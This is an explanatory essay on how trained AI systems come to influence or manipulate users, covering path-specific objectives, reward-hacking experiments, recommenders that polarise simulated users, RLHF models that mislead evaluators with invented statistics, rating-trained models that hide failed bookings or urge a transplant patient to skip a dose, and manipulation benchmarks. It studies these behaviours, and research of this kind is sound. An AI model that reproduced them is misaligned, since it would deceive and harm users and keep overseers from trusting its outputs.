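Both populations give the same results in every trial, because each reader starts with one post or the other. Showing someone both posts on different days doesn't help, since the first visit may already have changed their tastes. So if a third post is known to score 0.2, the designers can't tell whether the recommender should prefer it to the cliffhanger. The example adapts a pair of models from Avin and colleagues' proof.

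Designers can get an answer by making extra assumptions. The problem disappears if they assume a linear model, where effects add up. They can also assume that how a reader would respond to one post is statistically independent of how they would respond to the other, which gives the cliffhanger a score of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) likewise relies on independence between variables in different counterfactual worlds. Programmers can make such independence true in a simulation, but it is implausible for real readers, because someone with a free evening is more likely to make a long visit after either post.

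Statisticians have looked for ways around the problem, but *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes such effects as generally impossible to identify without stronger assumptions. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) defines a different kind of path-specific effect that can be identified even with a recanting witness. An agent trained on this effect would have a different objective, so designers would need a new proof that it had no incentive to change the user.

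*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) instead divides the treatment into components, so that future randomized trials can test claims about mediation. For an assistant, the components might be a message's facts and its tone, which a company could combine at random. This would help less with the cliffhanger, because visit length affects clicks along both kinds of path however the designers divide the post.

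A bad estimate might lead the agent to take the same harmful actions as before, as in the mace game, even without restoring the incentive. The designers might have no experiment that could reveal the mistake.

### What the agent learns to pursue

The theorem describes an optimal agent, whereas a trained network results from many small updates that made rewarded behaviour more likely. Different internal strategies can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. A recommender that learned to show angry posts when it was rewarded for real clicks might still show them in some situations after retraining on a better objective.

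*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), by Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, provides some evidence that good scoring doesn't fully determine what a model learns. They studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In this case, it meant writing a program that treats a test case specially, even an incorrect one, instead of solving the general problem. They instructed GPT-4o-mini in ways that encouraged this, sampled ten programs per problem, and kept only solutions that didn't do it, 146 in total. Then they trained models on these solutions with the instructions removed.

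After training, GPT-4o hacked more often, although every example it had learned from ended in an honest program. According to Azarbal, this can happen even when the training and test problems come from the same distribution. The reasoning written out in the examples probably explains the increase. In half of the examples it mentioned a test case, and in 32% it included an intention to pass the tests. Turner thinks training reinforces the thinking that led to an answer as well as the answer itself.

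The results varied between models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, did so less after this training, but still more than when the encouraging instructions stayed in the training data. Readers suggested that the effect might mostly disappear if the models trained on the programs without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable comparison. The models were also imitating examples rather than maximizing a reward, and special-casing a test is very different from influencing a person. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about path-specific objectives.

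The framing of a task in training can also change what an agent learns from the same rewards. A model that learns to hack its reward can go on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Presenting the hacking as acceptable during training can prevent this wider misbehavior, even though the model still learns to hack.

The design of *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, could help test whether incentives drive behaviour. Two versions of a task permit the same action, but the action helps the agent in only one of them. Most of the incentive comes from documents, logs and deadlines in the agent's workspace, so that the prompt doesn't hint at the answer. If an agent takes the action equally often in both versions, it probably isn't responding to the incentive.

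Researchers could adapt this to flattery by testing an assistant on two groups of simulated users, one whose mood affects their ratings and one that rates only quality. Earlier conversations would show the assistant which group a user belonged to. If the assistant flattered both groups equally, removing the incentive would probably do little to stop the flattery without further training.

### Whether the delicate part is stable

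An agent can still harm people by accident if the delicate part of the user's state isn't stable, even when the designers have split that state sensibly, their estimates are accurate, and the agent pursues exactly the objective they chose.

One example is enough to show that a person's views aren't stable, if an agent with no interest in those views changes them for the worse in the course of ordinary work. In the recommender simulation, tastes weren't stable, since they drifted even under random recommendations. Proving stability is much harder, because the claim covers every way an agent might behave without trying to change the views. Views can't be stable under all possible behaviour, since any harmful action a manipulator might take could also be the best action for some unrelated purpose. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and designers have to establish it by observation for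 the kinds of behaviour they expect.

Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume that removing the incentive is enough for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward. They suggest the same about political preferences, which already withstand pressure from competing sides. But competing pressures partly cancel out, whereas an assistant with a slight, unintended slant could push millions of people in the same direction every day. The fact that people's views survive election campaigns is weak evidence that they would withstand that kind of influence.

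Random behaviour is also a poor guide to what a capable agent will do. Suppose 5% of a site's videos are radicalizing, and a user currently finds those the most interesting. In a random feed, about one video in twenty would be radicalizing. A recommender that scores videos by the user's current tastes, held fixed, would choose radicalizing ones almost every time, because the user is likely to click on them. Neither system has an incentive to radicalize the user, but the recommender probably will. In other cases there may be no harmless option. If every available post changes people's opinions in some way, the recommender will change them however it calculates its scores.

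Randomized trials would provide direct evidence for stability. A company could assign some people to an assistant trained without the incentive and others to no assistant, then measure the delicate state for months. The trials should cover assistants with several different purposes, because each will have its own side effects. Averages alone could hide harm to some groups of users. The company should also check whether the highest-scoring answers are the ones that change people most, as in the mace game and the radicalizing videos.

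Even a large trial that finds no harm can miss harm that would affect many people. If none of 1,000 users suffers a particular harm, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a service with 100 million users, that would be 300,000 people. A more capable model may also find high-scoring answers that earlier models never tried, so the company would have to repeat the trial when it changed the model.

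## What trained systems do to users

A trial on real users can show that an assistant changed them, but not which part of its reward led it to do so. Training experiments come closer to identifying the cause, because the researchers choose the reward and can compare it with what they meant the system to do.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) reports an early experiment on simulated users. A recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing the opposing side makes people keener on their own. The recommender learned to identify a user's side, show mostly articles from the other side, and then switch to the user's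 own side for the second half of the session. It didn't do this to centrists, whose tastes it couldn't shift.

The polarising strategy earned about as many clicks as a simple one that tried sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the most successful. Repeated training runs still produced the polarising strategy, so an agent may change people even when it gains very little by doing so. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits its users in this way if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect later tastes. A programmer can simulate that world, but a real platform can't stop its recommendations from affecting people.

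### More approval without more correct answers

For language models, the gap between rewarded and intended variables is easiest to measure on tasks with a right answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's judgements, and the language model is then trained to score well with it.

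The intended variable was correctness, but the reward came from proxies for human judgement. For the questions, it came from two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and one on judgements of this particular task. For the programs, the code was rewarded if it passed the two simplest tests available, because people checking a program tended to try only two or three simple ones.

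After the model was trained, 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They didn't know whether the answer or program came from the original model or the trained one.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
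|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the reward model trained on judgements of this task, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

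The training made the models better at producing things that look like evidence. They invented plausible statistics, quoted the passage selectively, and argued consistently for wrong answers, where the original model had often contradicted itself. One program written by a trained model passed every test its evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to find because the code was tidier.

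These evaluators played no part in the training, so nothing the model did to them could affect its reward. By the graphical criterion, it therefore had no instrumental control incentive on their beliefs. It still misled them, because it had learned to satisfy stand-ins that made the same mistakes as people. Any design that scores an agent against a frozen model of its user has this problem. Freezing the user model means the agent gains nothing by changing the user, but the agent can still exploit the user model's errors of judgement.

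Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often, so the fault lay mainly in what the reward measured. But true correctness could be measured only because other people had answered the questions without a time limit or written thorough tests for the programs, and no comparable answer key exists for most business plans.

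The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. But the evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, and 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes, so carelessness doesn't explain the effect. A detector that looks inside the model did little better than chance here, though it had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

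### Training on users' ratings

Evaluators usually have no stake in an answer, but users often want to hear a particular one. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in four settings where they expected users' wish for a particular answer to cause trouble. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, and discarded the rest.

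| The user's situation | What the trained model did | What raised the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Feels tempted by drugs, violence or theft | Encouraged the temptation | Hearing that the desire was fine |
| Wants a booking, but the booking tool has failed | Claimed success, or steered the user away from booking | Not learning about the failure |
| Is unsure whether to do something harmful | Left out the risks | Enjoying the experience afterwards |
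| Asks a political question | Agreed strongly, however extreme the view | Hearing their opinion confirmed |

A designer would not want an assistant to serve any of the variables in the last column. Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

In the third setting, which had the longest causal path, the model had to change what the user did in order to benefit. A transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip one dose of the drug that stops the body rejecting the new organ. The model played down the danger, the patient skipped the dose and felt liberated, and that feeling could raise the ratings for the rest of the conversation.

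In the first and last settings, the model only had to learn what the user already wanted to hear. An objective that held users' desires fixed would probably have rewarded the same replies, since a chef who craves heroin before a critic's visit would give a high rating to a reply that recommended it. Such an objective removes the incentive to change people's desires, but not the incentive to indulge the harmful ones they already have.

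Most people might not reward a chatbot for such advice, so the researchers ran the first setting again with only 2% of users exploitable. The model had notes from earlier conversations that described exploitable users as gullible, for example, and the others as independent. It learned to give harmful advice to the exploitable users and sound advice to the rest. When a man named Mateo asked about his temper, the model suggested that he explore the causes of his anger if the notes described him as independent. If they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

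This comes close to the proposed test of flattery on users who reward it and users who don't. The same model treated the two groups differently, so its behaviour depended on what each group rewarded. The notes made the groups easy to tell apart. In follow-up experiments where half the users were exploitable, the model could also tell them apart by subtle differences in their first messages or by their replies, though this was sometimes harder.

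If only 2% of users are exploitable, ordinary testing would probably miss behaviour aimed at them. In 100 randomly chosen conversations, a company would expect to find about two such users. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training.

### Fixes that moved the problem

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A company that relied on those tests would have thought the model was safer.

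They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, it could stop the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival and wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. After the tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a short film or a trailer first.

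That reply is misleading because the model raised the user's doubt instead of mentioning the error. It contains no obvious lie, and a considerate friend might have written it, so a filter that looks for harmful statements can easily miss it. A rule that allows influence only through reasons and evidence would catch it only if the designers had decided that the assistant must disclose a failed booking.

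Filtering also failed where GPT-4o-mini could recognize the harm. In the temptation and politics settings, filtering removed much of the harmful behaviour from the training data, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained. In the reward hacking experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, a model likewise learned the behaviour the filter was meant to prevent, even though its training examples had passed the filter.

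It is less clear whether the models intended any of this. When the researchers gave them a private space to reason, some of the text was consistent with a plan to manipulate the user. More often, the models seemed to be rationalizing whatever behavior training had rewarded. Designers who wait for evidence of intent before acting could therefore miss a harmful incentive.

Williams and colleagues simulated their users and wrote the instructions that made them exploitable, so the results don't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. The results do suggest that a small minority could be enough for a system to learn it.

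### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Real people supplied the ratings for the flattering update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model also urged users towards impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

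Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. MONA's researchers similarly acknowledge that a short horizon does not protect against flattery. A longer horizon would have helped only if people who enjoyed the flattery had later become dissatisfied with it, rather than attached to the model.

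OpenAI could also have looked for flattery more directly. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company's instructions told testers to focus on tone and style but did not explicitly mention flattery. In response to the problem, OpenAI planned to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions, and to add safeguards for honesty.

The episode confirms that a model can please users in ways its designers didn't intend, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments about the cause, since user ratings were one of several changes in the update. OpenAI also described the model's behavior rather than any measured effect on users' beliefs or mood.

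### How often models manipulate and whether it works

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model's messages are manipulative separately from whether they persuade people, because manipulation can fail and honest messages can also persuade. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens someone's ability to reason, and counts eight tactics as signs of it, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency.

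The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to give their view on a public policy, a choice of investments or a choice of health supplements. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The team instructed one version of Gemini to use manipulative tactics and another not to deceive people or invent facts. The remaining participants read cards that favoured one side.

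Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. In the policy conversations, the only ones where the team counted tactics, 30.3% of replies from the first version and 8.8% from the second contained at least one. The outcomes differed much less:

| Topic | The model compared with the cards | Effect of instructions to manipulate |
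|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions had more influence on three of four measures | No significant difference |
| Investments | Both versions had more influence on three of four measures | Strengthened existing views more, with no significant difference on the other measures |
| Health supplements | The version without these instructions strengthened existing views less than the cards did | Won over more people who had preferred the other supplement |

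The manipulative version used these tactics in more than three times as many replies about policy, with no detectable gain. Most of the model's influence in those replies probably came from something other than the tactics, such as its arguments or the experience of discussing them. The cards can't show which, because they were also one-sided but couldn't answer questions.

People changed their minds more in conversations where the model disparaged a group or cast doubt on the world around the user, and less where it appealed to fear or guilt. This doesn't show that appeals to fear reduce influence, because the model might use them when someone is already resisting. The resistance would then explain both the appeal to fear and the smaller change of mind.

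Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap in conversations about everyday problems. In their study, 1,035 people in the UK and US asked GPT-4o for advice on subjects such as loneliness, work and saving. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim that was bad for the user, such as making them more dependent on it. In others it had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, or no hidden aim. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved by about 16 points out of 100 on average. That figure counts movement in either direction, so it includes the normal variation in how people answer the same question twice.

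The researchers then applied nine scores from earlier work on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Only one, a general score for persuasiveness, was significantly related to how far people's ratings moved, and its correlation was only 0.137, where 1 would be a perfect match. Language models' direct predictions of the change did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but were still wrong by about 15 points on average. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) in which a hidden aim alone influenced people almost as much as one combined with explicit psychological tactics.

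Monitoring an assistant for manipulative language is worthwhile, but it doesn't measure influence. An assistant that never uses such language could still change its users' beliefs a great deal.

### Benchmarks without people

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found very different results with simulated users. It tested 13 models in 1,000 short conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, and a version of the same model scored the conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative tactics. Four models had average totals above 30: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Flattering feedback was among the most common tactics.

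Yue and colleagues found that the more a model manipulated its simulated users, the less they resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. The studies with people found nothing comparable. One reason may be that Yue and colleagues compared averages over 200 conversations, which removes most of the variation between individuals. Another is that GPT-4o both played the victim and judged the conversation, so the correlation may partly reflect GPT-4o's predictions of how manipulation works. Simulated users are useful for finding out what a model will attempt, but much less useful for predicting its effect on people.

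The benchmark also shows that a model's behaviour can depend on the goal it is given. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue aims such as prolonging the conversation or making the user dependent, its score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. When they told it to give complete information and respect the user's autonomy, the same scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Neither instruction greatly changed how well the simulated users resisted GPT-5.4.

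Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in 13,590 scenarios without human targets and found that no model was consistently more manipulative than the others across tasks. The models' rankings on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.055, and the most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative in a sales task. A company therefore cannot rely on a single test to tell how manipulative a model is.

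In the sales task, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions about a product. The honesty of the models' answers depended mainly on how good the product was, and they misled the buyer more when the truth would have lost the sale. Any assistant that argues honestly only because honesty achieves its goal poses this risk, which a test using only good products would have missed.

Another task gives some support to the idea that removing an incentive changes behaviour. Two copies of a model divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claimed to value them, so a copy could get more by exaggerating. Zaman and colleagues then introduced a penalty of 250 tokens for misstating a value, so lying was certain to lose tokens. Five of the six models almost stopped lying. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, lied in about one case in ten and barely responded to the penalty. Removing the gain from lying therefore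 worked on models that took that gain into account. But the penalty was a rule of the game, so the result doesn't show that a model already trained to lie would stop if its developers changed the reward.

Zaman and colleagues also conclude that merely describing an incentive in a model's instructions has almost no effect, but their results are less clear-cut. In one task, an assistant sorted 20 emails for a product manager and was told in a hidden instruction that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, counted against its performance. Wording the incentive more strongly made little difference on average, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 it mattered about as much as whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation.

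The email task also shows that an assistant can influence someone without telling them anything. When permitted to manipulate, Llama wrongly hid messages about the unwelcome topic at a rate 72 percentage points higher than it did other messages, while Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost none in any version of the task. A manager who never sees the complaints will conclude that customers are happy. Checking the assistant's statements would not reveal this influence, because it comes from missing evidence.

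### Whether persuasion runs through evidence

Information may explain more of a model's influence on people than manipulative tactics do. Akbulut and colleagues summarize several experiments that point this way. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of factual material in a model's replies mattered most, and that tailoring replies to the individual had only small effects. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The evidence on tailoring is mixed, since Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages matched to someone's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

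This is reassuring only if the facts are true, and Hackenburg and colleagues also found that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Suppose a short reply makes four claims, all true, and a long one makes ten, of which seven are true. If each claim moves a reader by one point, the long reply is two and a half times as persuasive, but three of its ten points come from false claims. A researcher who only counted claims would attribute all ten points to information.

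In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, invented statistics persuaded people who were trying to reason well and had money at stake. An assistant can therefore influence users through its claims without giving them real evidence. Checking its facts may do more to keep its persuasion honest than checking its tone.

Talking with an AI can also make people more or less likely to believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), cited by Shen and colleagues, found that such conversations durably reduced belief. In 2026, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues reported the opposite effect in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Bob, who disliked conspiracy theories but would have come to enjoy them, could therefore be at risk from a persuasive assistant as well as from a feed.

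One way to test whether a model influences users through facts is to remove the facts from a conversation and see whether it still persuades. If it persuades less, some of the influence probably came through the facts, but this doesn't show that all of it did, as complete mediation requires. A model told to avoid facts may also write shorter, vaguer and less confident replies, any of which could affect the reader.

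None of these experiments tests complete mediation. Most measure the belief the model was trying to change and perhaps one related action, but not the rest of the user's state, such as trust in other people or the habit of consulting the model, where unintended influence would appear. Comparing tactics across conversations doesn't solve the problem either, because a user trait such as stubbornness can affect both the model's choice of tactics and the outcome.

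The clearest sign that a model influences people's actions other than by changing their beliefs would be people who still disagreed with it but signed a petition for its side anyway. In the Saudi experiment that Kwon and Roth reanalysed, a group like this provided the evidence against complete mediation. The policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues could not detect such people, because the researchers offered each participant only the petition that matched their final view.

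A company could test this more directly by randomly assigning users to plain or warm versions of replies that make the same claims, then comparing the groups' beliefs, mood, trust and later use of the app. Random assignment would keep hidden differences between users from biasing the comparison, and because the claims are the same, any reliable difference between the groups would come from something other than the evidence. Equal averages would be less conclusive, since opposite effects on different people can cancel out. The test would also be harder to run over a whole conversation, because the tone of one answer can change what the user asks next.
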